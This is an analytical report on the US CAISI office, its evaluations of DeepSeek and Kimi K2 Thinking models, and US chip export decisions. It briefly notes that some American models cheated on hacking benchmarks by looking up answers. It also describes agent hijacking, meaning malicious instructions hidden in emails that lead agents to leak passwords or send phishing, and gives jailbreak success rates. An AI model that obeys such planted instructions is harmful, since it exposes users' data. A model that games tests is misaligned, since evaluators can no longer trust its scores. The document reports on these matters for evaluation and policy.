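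The plan does not require consultation with CAISI on new chip controls. The omission seems deliberate, because the plan requires such consultation elsewhere. The Director of National Intelligence must consult CAISI on the AI assurance standard, and the revised cyber playbooks must direct agencies' security officers to consult it after an incident. Loose drafting is still a possible explanation, since the plan treats Commerce as one body on chips and the Secretary could have brought CAISI in.

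Under the plan, Commerce would also promote exports by collecting industry proposals for packages of American chips, models and software to sell to allies. These deals had to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards." The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) expected requirements like those in Trump's recent Middle East deals, aimed at spreading American AI while protecting national security. CAISI's job includes AI security standards, but the White House gave it no role in these exports either.

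### A new name or a new purpose

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) said the office would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. Others disagreed about whether the commercial focus or the safety evaluations mattered more.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." MacKenzie reported for the group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Carson welcomed the attention to security holes and to risks from both American and foreign models, and said Congress now had to provide enough money and authority. Carson had warned in February against losing the government's technical staff, and had an interest in treating the announcement as a commitment the administration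 could be held to.

The texts support Carson's view of the testing. They also show that promoting innovation was already one of the office's aims under Biden. NIST (2024) said that the Institute's work would "help accelerate safe AI innovation," and the US Department of Commerce introduced its strategy with the claim that "safety fosters innovation." The Action Plan went further than Lutnick's statement in some respects. It acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produces a given output, and it gave CAISI a part in research on AI control, meaning ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it works against its overseers. This restored some of the concern with autonomy that had dropped out in June. The firings at NIST also fit Carson's view, though they are only limited evidence for it.

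"Core mission" still overstates what remained if it means everything the Institute had to do. The work on discrimination, privacy and harassment was gone, as was the annual report to the President. Ball would probably welcome the first cut, having argued that Biden's idea of AI safety was "hopelessly broad" and had made the subject needlessly partisan. The benefit of dropping the report is less clear.

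Paulo Carvão of the Harvard Kennedy School changed position within a month. On June 4, Carvão (2025) wrote that the announcement, in somewhat contradictory language, confirmed the administration's commitment to standards and moved the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation." By July, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness. They argued that security is easier to measure than safety but may be too narrow, because safety includes a commitment to limit long-term and catastrophic harm.

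One of their main pieces of evidence is a link between the new center and OpenAI's March proposal to turn the Institute into a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. They read this as a preference for speed over scrutiny. The evidence is weak because Biden had already made the Institute the government's main contact for AI developers five months before OpenAI's proposal. They also classified 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan and found that nearly 94% of civil society groups stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favored faster development. These findings are useful evidence of what people wanted from the plan, but not of what the center would do.

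Their argument is stronger on the parts of the mandate that concern the public. Lutnick's list describes harm only in terms of national security and includes nothing to replace the social harms in Biden's memorandum. The center's international duties also support their argument. That June, an essay in Tech Policy Press argued that the center now wanted "capture" of other countries' rules, whereas the Institute had sought cooperation, though it conceded that the Institute had also been meant to extend American dominance.

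In CAISI's work on foreign models, the part of its mandate closest to export controls, it is least clear whether competitiveness had replaced safety. Measuring Chinese developers' progress helps show who is ahead. It can also be safety work, because anyone can download an open-weight model and American safeguards do not restrain it. In March, Ball had asked what would happen if the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had catastrophic capabilities and could not be recalled, and he gave this as a reason to keep the Institute. The Action Plan asked CAISI to look for backdoors in Chinese models and to check whether they repeated Communist Party talking points. The center's first published tests of such models, later in 2025, had to serve both competitiveness and safety.

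## The first tests of Chinese models, 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, released R1, a model much better than most American investors expected from a Chinese company. Nvidia then had the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. That made DeepSeek the obvious company to start with when CAISI began publishing tests of Chinese models. The center released its DeepSeek evaluation on September 30 and a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on December 12.

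American officials were testing Chinese models before the AI Action Plan told CAISI to. About two weeks before the plan came out, Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) described a government memo on the tests. The State and Commerce Departments were asking the models a standard set of questions in Chinese and English to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's official positions. CAISI's two evaluations include a test of this kind, along with measures of ability and popularity. The DeepSeek evaluation also covers cost and security.

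### How CAISI tested DeepSeek

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Like the DeepSeek models, gpt-oss is open-weight. The other three are closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's or a partner's service.

The tests used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method), 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. CAISI staff downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran the models themselves instead of using the company's online service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The results therefore apply to the models without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own app.

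In December CAISI put the scores of both evaluations side by side for eight of the benchmarks. The figures are the percentage of tasks each model solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | R1 | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking competition problems) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
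| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
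| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

CAISI's main finding was that the best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The lead was 33.5 percentage points on Cybench but only 1.2 on MMLU-Pro. CAISI also said that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and hacking, in relative terms. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a gap of about 12 points, or 22% more tasks. On the two hacking benchmarks, the best American model solved over 80% more tasks.

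"The best U.S. model" also varies by row, since it means whichever model did better on that benchmark. This is a reasonable way to compare the two countries, but it obscures how mixed the results were for individual models. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on the science benchmark and both mathematics benchmarks. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of the eight benchmarks. Except for hacking, someone who wanted to download a model and run it privately could reasonably have concluded from these scores that the Chinese one was better.

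DeepSeek's models had also improved quickly. R1 solved about a quarter of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, while V3.1, released in August, solved 55%. On Cybench, R1 solved about a sixth of the tasks and V3.1 solved 40%.

Independent scores are useful because developers tend to overstate their own models' performance. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI measured lower scores than developers had reported on some benchmarks, especially in software engineering. In November, however, NIST disclosed that some American models had passed some of CAISI's hacking tests by cheating, for example by finding the answer online. NIST described successful cheating as fairly rare on most benchmarks and did not say that it had changed the September scores, so the large gap in hacking scores probably remains.

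### The cost of equal results

CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to perform at a similar level on the 13 performance benchmarks. This surprised people because DeepSeek was famous for being cheap. But developers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, so a model at half the price per token can still cost more per task if it needs three times as many tokens. According to Ticong, CAISI's totals included retries and the model's use of software tools.

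In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored open models called Dolphin, complained that CAISI had accused DeepSeek, with "no methodology provided," of costing more per token. He seems to be wrong on both points. CAISI's claim was about the cost of equal performance, not the cost per token, and according to Daily Security Review, the report explained why it paired V3.1 with a smaller American model and acknowledged the limits of the comparison.

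*The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk*, a news story reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, raises better objections. CAISI based its cost comparison on the prices of the companies' online services, although it had run DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights for the other tests. A company with its own servers might pay much less than the online price, or more if the servers sit idle most of the day. DeepSeek had also released newer models in the weeks before the report, with the same performance and prices more than 50% lower.

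That price cut would probably have reversed the result. Tasks that cost $1.00 with V3.1 cost about $0.65 with GPT-5-mini, and would have cost $0.50 with a DeepSeek model that used the same number of tokens at half the price. CAISI can't be blamed much for missing models that came out just before publication, but a cost comparison that goes out of date this fast is poor evidence of a national advantage. NIST tested DeepSeek V4 in May 2026 and found it more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks.

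### Hijacked agents and jailbreaks

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading a user's email or running programs. NIST describes agent hijacking as an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize the morning's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the user's passwords. A robust agent would ignore that instruction and write the summary.

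CAISI staged such attacks in a simulated environment. Agents built on R1-0528, which it considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. The absolute rates were also high. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. In another set of attacks, Daily Security Review says, V3.1 wrote phishing emails 48% of the time, while the leading American model never did.

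The American frontier models in the hijacking comparison were GPT-5 and Opus 4, both closed. CAISI also tested gpt-oss, but the finding was weaker than "12 times": gpt-oss was at least as robust as every DeepSeek model. People who repeat the "12 times" figure tend to omit that it refers to the frontier models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026), for example, wrote that DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than "their U.S. counterparts." CNAS wrote this about nine months after CAISI's test, and the DeepSeek model was already a few months old when CAISI tested it.

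A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. With one common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests about harmful biology, hacking and other cybercrime, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong gives slightly different figures, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, perhaps because they cover other models or requests.

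Hartford argued that open models generally have fewer safeguards than closed ones, so CAISI should have compared DeepSeek with open models such as Meta's Llama or Mistral's. It's fair to criticize CAISI for leaving those two out, but it did include one American open model, gpt-oss, which refused most of the jailbroken requests that DeepSeek's models answered. So openness alone doesn't explain the result. Hartford's other explanation, that DeepSeek spent less on safety training, seems likely, but the weakness is no less of a problem for users. Hartford also called gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak." That may be true with other jailbreaking techniques, since CAISI's figure covers only one.

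The jailbreak result matters mainly for companies that offer a DeepSeek model to customers. A determined criminal doesn't need a jailbreak, because people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledges. The capabilities of such a model are better evidence of how dangerous it is in a criminal's hands, and V3.1 was well behind the best American model on both hacking benchmarks.

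### The CCP alignment score

CAISI also measured how often a model repeats the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). According to Daily Security Review, the September test had 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, which models answered in their own words. For these questions, CAISI had listed party talking points that it considered inaccurate or misleading. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of a question's talking points that the model's answer agrees with. If a question has five talking points and the answer agrees with one, that answer scores 20%.

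DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of the talking points as the American ones. Even in Chinese, though, V3.1 repeated relatively few. Ticong gives its scores as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The difference appeared in downloaded weights, so it came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

The cause is harder to identify. A model trained on a lot of Chinese text will pick up the opinions in that text, and a developer that has to obey Chinese censorship law may also train the model to give approved answers. The score can't separate the two. It may also miss some censorship. By CAISI's definition, a model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre repeats no talking points and would seem to score zero on that question, though refusing to answer is plainly censorship. Hartford makes the good point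 that the score also can't show whether Chinese models are more biased than American ones overall, because CAISI looked only for one government's talking points.

The score also provides little information about models that other companies build from Chinese ones. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found that models derived from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's don't always follow the same censorship guidelines. One derived model's answer was that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in "internment-type facilities."

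### Adoption

The September announcement said that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in adoption, among other areas, but also that downloads of its models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. Both can be true because DeepSeek began the year almost unknown. Other figures make the American lead look less secure. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. This was about 25% more than gpt-oss received in its first month.

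People who download an open-weight model often modify it and publish the result. CAISI counted more modified models built on Alibaba's Qwen than on the models of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. Meinhardt and colleagues found that models from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, while models from American developers made up 15.8%.

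None of these numbers measures use very well. One download can serve a million people or none, and closed models such as GPT-5 can't be downloaded. But the numbers seem good enough to show that Chinese companies were ahead in open models, which the announcement's summary of DeepSeek's shortcomings did not make clear.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, and CAISI tested it the same month. The center judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but called it only a "modest improvement" on V3.1. Kimi scored within 1.5 points of V3.1 on four of the eight benchmarks in the table. The largest gain was on CVE-Bench, where Kimi solved 50.5% of tasks and V3.1 solved 36.7%. "Modest" slightly understates that gain, though Kimi did no better than V3.1 on the other hacking benchmark.

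CAISI emphasized that Kimi still trailed older American models, such as GPT-5 and Opus 4, when working as an agent on hacking and software tasks. It did not mention in its findings that Kimi scored highest of the seven models on one of the mathematics benchmarks, or that it beat Opus 4 on three benchmarks. It did say that Kimi had advanced the open-weight frontier, meaning the best performance of any downloadable model. Kimi outscored gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks.

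CAISI used a larger set of questions and talking points for the censorship test than it had in September, so the scores aren't comparable. It also added Spanish and Arabic. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, roughly the same share as for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. They agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

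This pattern suggests the effect on foreign users may be small, since an American company using Kimi in English would see far less of the party line than a user in Shanghai writing in Chinese. The pattern doesn't show whether Moonshot censored the model deliberately, because Chinese-language training text could also produce a gap between languages.

A month after its release, Kimi had 10% as many downloads as R1 had at the same age and under 5% as many as gpt-oss. This implies that gpt-oss had at least twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, so an American company could still attract more downloads than DeepSeek with an open model.

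CAISI published nothing on how easily attackers could hijack or jailbreak Kimi. The December update compared ability, ideology and popularity but left out the security tests. This omission is probably the best evidence in either evaluation for critics who think the center had moved from safety to competition. A more innocent explanation is that CAISI had only a few weeks and wanted to publish while the model was new. The center returned to safeguards and security when it assessed GLM-5.2 in 2026, which makes this explanation more likely.

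### "American AI dominates"

In the September announcement, Lutnick claimed much more than the results showed. He called the work a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted."

"Trailing far behind" fairly describes the hacking scores, but not the 1.2-point gap in general knowledge or the mathematics benchmarks on which V3.1 beat one of the two American frontier models. Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, discussed the same results in *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025). He wrote that DeepSeek was nearly equal to American models in science and mathematics and had made dramatic progress.

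Other rankings also make "dominates" hard to defend. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best models from four Chinese companies were in a statistical tie for first place with the leading American models on December 4. Meinhardt and colleagues, who report this, warn that developers can game such rankings. Voters also judge answers by taste, and most don't ask models to find flaws in software, so CAISI's tests are better evidence of how models perform on difficult technical work.

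CAISI itself was more careful, saying that DeepSeek's security problems and censorship "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Daily Security Review says the researchers described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they tested. But the headline on the story MEXC reposted said the US government had labeled DeepSeek a national security risk. The December evaluation came with no statement from Lutnick. It said that Kimi "still lags behind leading U.S. models" but that its release showed "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more companies reaching the open-weight frontier. This assessment seems to fit the scores in both evaluations better.

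Hartford called the September report a "political hit piece disguised as science." The most serious charge is that CAISI failed to distinguish between different ways of using DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own app sends users' questions to servers in China, but DeepSeek receives nothing when people download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Hartford argued that CAISI made local use look like a spying risk by counting downloads while warning about national security, and that the report contained no evidence of spyware or backdoors.

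Hartford is right that these are separate risks and that an announcement for the general public should have explained the difference. But CAISI did not claim that the weights send data to China, and its security tests are most relevant to people who run the model themselves. An agent on a company's own server can still read a malicious email and send a password to whoever wrote it. Hartford suggests watching a local model's network traffic while it answers questions, but this would not reveal the weakness, because the model isn't reading an attacker's instructions at the time.

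Hartford also objected to the private benchmarks, which outsiders can't reproduce. This is a real drawback, but evaluators have good reason to keep some questions secret, since NIST found that models sometimes looked up the answers to public tests. Outsiders can still rerun the public benchmarks, including several in the table.

The measurements are much sounder than the way they were presented. Critics found little wrong with the scores, and their best criticisms are of CAISI's choice of comparisons and Lutnick's description of them. The cost figure is the weakest of the main findings.

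### Safety, competition and exports

The hijacking and jailbreak tests are safety work by almost any definition, and would have fitted easily into the old AI Safety Institute. The results on cost and adoption are about competition, and the hacking benchmarks are relevant to both safety and competition. The censorship score is harder to place because it concerns foreign influence, which is a security issue in CAISI's mandate but has little to do with the catastrophic risks that the Institute was set up to study.

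In Washington, people first used the report to argue against the use of Chinese models in the United States. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios (*AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, 2025) that he hoped the report would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies called Chinese models "Huawei on steroids," referring to the telecom company. Neither comment was about exports of American chips.

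Neither of CAISI's announcements mentions export controls. Coverage of the full DeepSeek report doesn't describe any recommendation about them either. Daily Security Review lists several recommendations for developers, buyers and policymakers, but none on exports. Burnham wanted tighter controls and had good reason to quote CAISI in support, but presented the proposals as FDD's own.

Burnham argued that American chip controls were insufficient because DeepSeek had improved a great deal under them. In Burnham's view, the Commerce Department should restrict more exports, including chip design software and minerals used in chipmaking, and hire more people to enforce the rules. But the same results could support different policies. An official who thought the controls were working could point to the gap in hacking and software engineering, while one who thought them futile could point to DeepSeek's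 progress and propose selling China the chips.

To choose between these readings, BIS would need to know which chips DeepSeek had used, how it got them and how much better its models would be with more. Burnham notes that American officials had investigated whether DeepSeek obtained restricted Nvidia chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, which remained unproven. If it was true, DeepSeek's progress would support better enforcement more than new restrictions. CAISI's announcements describe how good the Chinese models were but give no estimate of the computing power behind any of them, so a licensing officer could not learn from the announcements how much difference a shipment of chips would make.

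## Chip export decisions since April 2025

Between April and August 2025, the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again and asked for a share of the revenue. CAISI published its first test of a Chinese model at the end of September, so officials had no published CAISI results to cite in those decisions. Results were available in January 2026, when BIS opened the way for sales of the much faster H200, and in November, when it issued a rule on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries.

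### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, to fit under limits that BIS had set in 2023. Its total processing performance is about 2,370, and BIS required licenses for chips of its kind starting at 2,400. But its memory, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, is faster than that of Nvidia's H100, which BIS did not let China buy. The H20 was a poor choice for training a language model, but its fast memory made it a good choice for running one, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces text.

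On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. BIS did not publish a rule. Nvidia told investors about the requirement six days later and said officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A Commerce spokesperson said the department was acting on the President's directive. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

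In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses after all. Lutnick explained the change on CNBC. He described the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip, said the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and tied the sales to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and mostly buy from China. These reasons concern market share and bargaining, but the claim that a fourth-best chip would do little harm is partly technical, and CAISI might have been able to check it by testing what Chinese models could do when running on H20s.

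The following month Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its American rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had first asked for 20%. Nvidia told investors in late August that the government had not yet written the payment into a regulation. Doing so would have raised legal problems, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a license application. The arrangement also gave the government a financial interest in approving sales.

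BIS never published its reasoning on the H20, so it had no document in which to credit the center. In April 2025 the center was still the AI Safety Institute, and its staff had spent the winter expecting to lose their jobs. Officials may have asked the staff for advice in private.

### The H200

Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would take 25%. He said he had told Xi Jinping, China's leader. Five weeks later, BIS issued a rule that set the conditions for carrying out Trump's decision. BIS said in its press release that the rule followed the President's announcement.

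By BIS's measure, an H200 is almost seven times as fast as an H20. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200 as an example, has a processing performance of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, close to the rule's ceilings of 21,000 and 6,500. It looks as though BIS chose the products first and then set the ceilings to fit them. BIS could instead have decided which models Chinese developers should not be able to train or run and worked back to the chips they would need, but it would have needed help from people who test models.

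BIS justified the rule as a way to keep America's technological superiority but did not explain how selling faster chips to a rival would do that. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, gave a more commercial reason in its press release, saying the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem."

The conditions are supposed to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The main one caps shipments to China at 50% of shipments to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Those chips would have 7.9 billion units of processing performance, ten times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical country over three years.

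The government collects its 25% as a tariff, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by the data-center services company Introl. Two details of the rule help explain how a tariff could apply to Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan. BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from anywhere except the United States, and the laboratory checks must take place on American soil. The chips therefore pass through American customs, where the government can tax them as imports rather than as exports.

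A few of the conditions concern AI models. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s must not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone the exporter hasn't disclosed, unless BIS agrees. It also must not give military users remote access to algorithms trained on the chips. Read literally, the condition on weights would stop a cloud company from publishing open-weight models trained on its H200s, although many Chinese developers release their models this way. BIS did not explain whether it intended this or who would check compliance.

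The rule does not mention CAISI, NIST or any test of a model. CAISI had published its DeepSeek evaluation 15 weeks earlier and its Kimi evaluation five weeks earlier, and Lutnick had promoted the DeepSeek evaluation as proof of American dominance. BIS based its argument on American leadership in AI, which CAISI had just tried to measure, so it could easily have cited the results. The omission is the best public evidence that the center had no influence on a chip decision.

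### Sales outside China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, reminded exporters that they also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign branches. BIS had introduced this requirement in November 2023. Combined with the H200 rule, it means that a Shanghai company's application for H200s can be reviewed case by case if the chips are going to Shanghai, but BIS presumes it will refuse if they are going to the same company's data center in Malaysia.

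In July 2026 BIS let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there receive advanced chips without a license. BIS cited the country's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to prevent diversion, and its promise to match its investments in American data centers. Commerce had agreed to the outline of the deal in May 2025. The announcement gives no limit on the number of chips and does not mention the models buyers might train or run on them.

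BIS was stricter about chipmaking equipment. In August 2025 it ended an arrangement that let some foreign companies send American chipmaking tools to their factories in China without a license. Kessler said the arrangement put American companies at a disadvantage. Introl reports that the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix then received licenses that they have to renew every year.

### The rule on remote access

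A Chinese company can rent time on a machine in Norway or Malaysia and train a model on chips that never enter China. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to extend export controls to such rentals, and the House passed it 369 to 22.

The administration was already working on its own rule before the Nvidia scandal of November 2026 (The Information, *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*). BIS released the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later, without prior public comment. Its stated aim, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

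BIS did this by controlling exports of the chips rather than their rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are for a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under US arms embargoes. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

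Suppose a data center in Norway rents 700 H200s to a company from Hangzhou. That is about 11.1 million units, so the exporter doesn't need a license under this control. If a linked data center in Sweden rents the same company another 100, the total rises to 12.7 million and further shipments need a license. The control also covers chips already abroad if they change hands or their owner starts using them for such customers. Data centers that were over the limit when the rule came out have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

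The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick judged the risk of diversion higher than normal. Buyers with American headquarters are mostly exempt. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past rentals "significant but contestable." BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

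The rule's most direct effect on the center was to end its only formal role in export controls. That role came from an unused control on model weights, which the rule formally repealed along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and does not mention the center. Johnson does not mention the center either, but connects the rule to growing concern about AI's use in hacking and bioweapon design, two of the dangers the center tests for. The rule's full text is 132 pages and may cite technical work that a press release would leave out.

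The credit to other agencies is unusual. A few days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that Commerce was finishing the rule and suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Commerce officials may have wanted to distance themselves from a rule they didn't like, or the White House may have taken the work away from them.

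### Megaspeed

Commerce was criticized that week over Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence it had done so, and maintains that it takes export law seriously. Singapore has investigated the company for possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then went on television and blamed Commerce. He said that the Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Catalini and Rugaber also cite a New York Times report that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales.

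If Bessent meant the Entity List, this is puzzling, because additions need only a majority, and State, Defense and the Treasury would be three votes out of five. But the Treasury doesn't always take part, and without it State and Defense could be sure of only two votes out of four, a tie. It's also possible that nobody put the proposal to a vote. In any case, departments with formal votes could not get Commerce to act for months, so a testing office without a vote can't expect to do better by sending a report.

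Trump gave a different explanation for the delay. He suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said he understood both sides (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Trump was leaving that day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time in 2026.

Bessent also said on November 20 that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits, according to Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). A week earlier, he had said Trump was clear that China should get nothing above the H100. That position is hard to reconcile with the January rule, since the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory.

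Lutnick has agreed to testify to Congress about Nvidia (The National, *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia*, 2026). He is due to testify under oath before the Senate on December 17, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026). Senators could ask whether anyone at Commerce sought the center's view on these sales.

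### The signs of voice

The table applies the four signs of voice to the main decisions.

| Decision | Who decided | Formal role for the center | Asked for evidence beforehand | Center's evidence cited | Decision changed by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 license requirement, April 2025 | Commerce, on Trump's directive | None | Not known | No published rule | No sign |
| H20 reversal and 15% payment, July and August 2025 | Trump and Lutnick | None | Not known | No published rule | No sign |
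| H200 sales, December 2025 and January 2026 | Trump; BIS wrote the conditions | None | Not known | No | No sign |
| License-free chips for the UAE, July 2026 | Commerce, under a deal between the two governments | None announced | Not known | Not in the announcement | No sign |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Treasury and National Security Council; BIS issued the rule | None announced | Not known | Not in the announcement | No sign |

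The "not known" entries are weak evidence either way, because license reviews are confidential. If there were a 50% chance that officials consulted the center on some license, and one in ten such consultations became public, the lack of a public report would lower that chance only to about 47%.

The H200 rule is better evidence of whether BIS used the center's work than any number of secret license reviews, because BIS can cite the center in a published rule. For illustration, if there is a 50% chance that BIS used the center's work on a rule, and BIS would cite the center 60% of the time when it had, the absence of a citation lowers that chance to about 29%.

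The Megaspeed dispute is an intermediate case. Officials were openly blaming each other and listing the agencies on their side, so if the center had taken a position, someone would have had a motive to mention it. But the dispute was about where some servers had gone, and the center probably would have had no position on that.

### The American AI Exports Program

Other parts of Commerce promote chip sales, even as BIS restricts some of them. In July 2025, Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program through Executive Order 14320, issued alongside the AI Action Plan. The program is meant to sell allies and partners a complete package of chips, software, models and applications, so that they build on American rather than Chinese technology.

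Cassidy Levy's *Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025) describes how the program selects export packages. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries or regions. The Secretary of Commerce chooses among them after consulting State, Defense, Energy and the White House science office, and the chosen packages get priority access to federal financing. In October 2025 Commerce asked industry how to define a package, how much foreign involvement to allow and how the government should judge proposals.

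Commerce's export promotion staff will also work from a new office in San Francisco, close to the main AI companies. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* page describes it as the main gateway for companies that want the government's help selling abroad. The office has no role in testing, despite its name. Neither this page nor Cassidy Levy's summary mentions CAISI or BIS.

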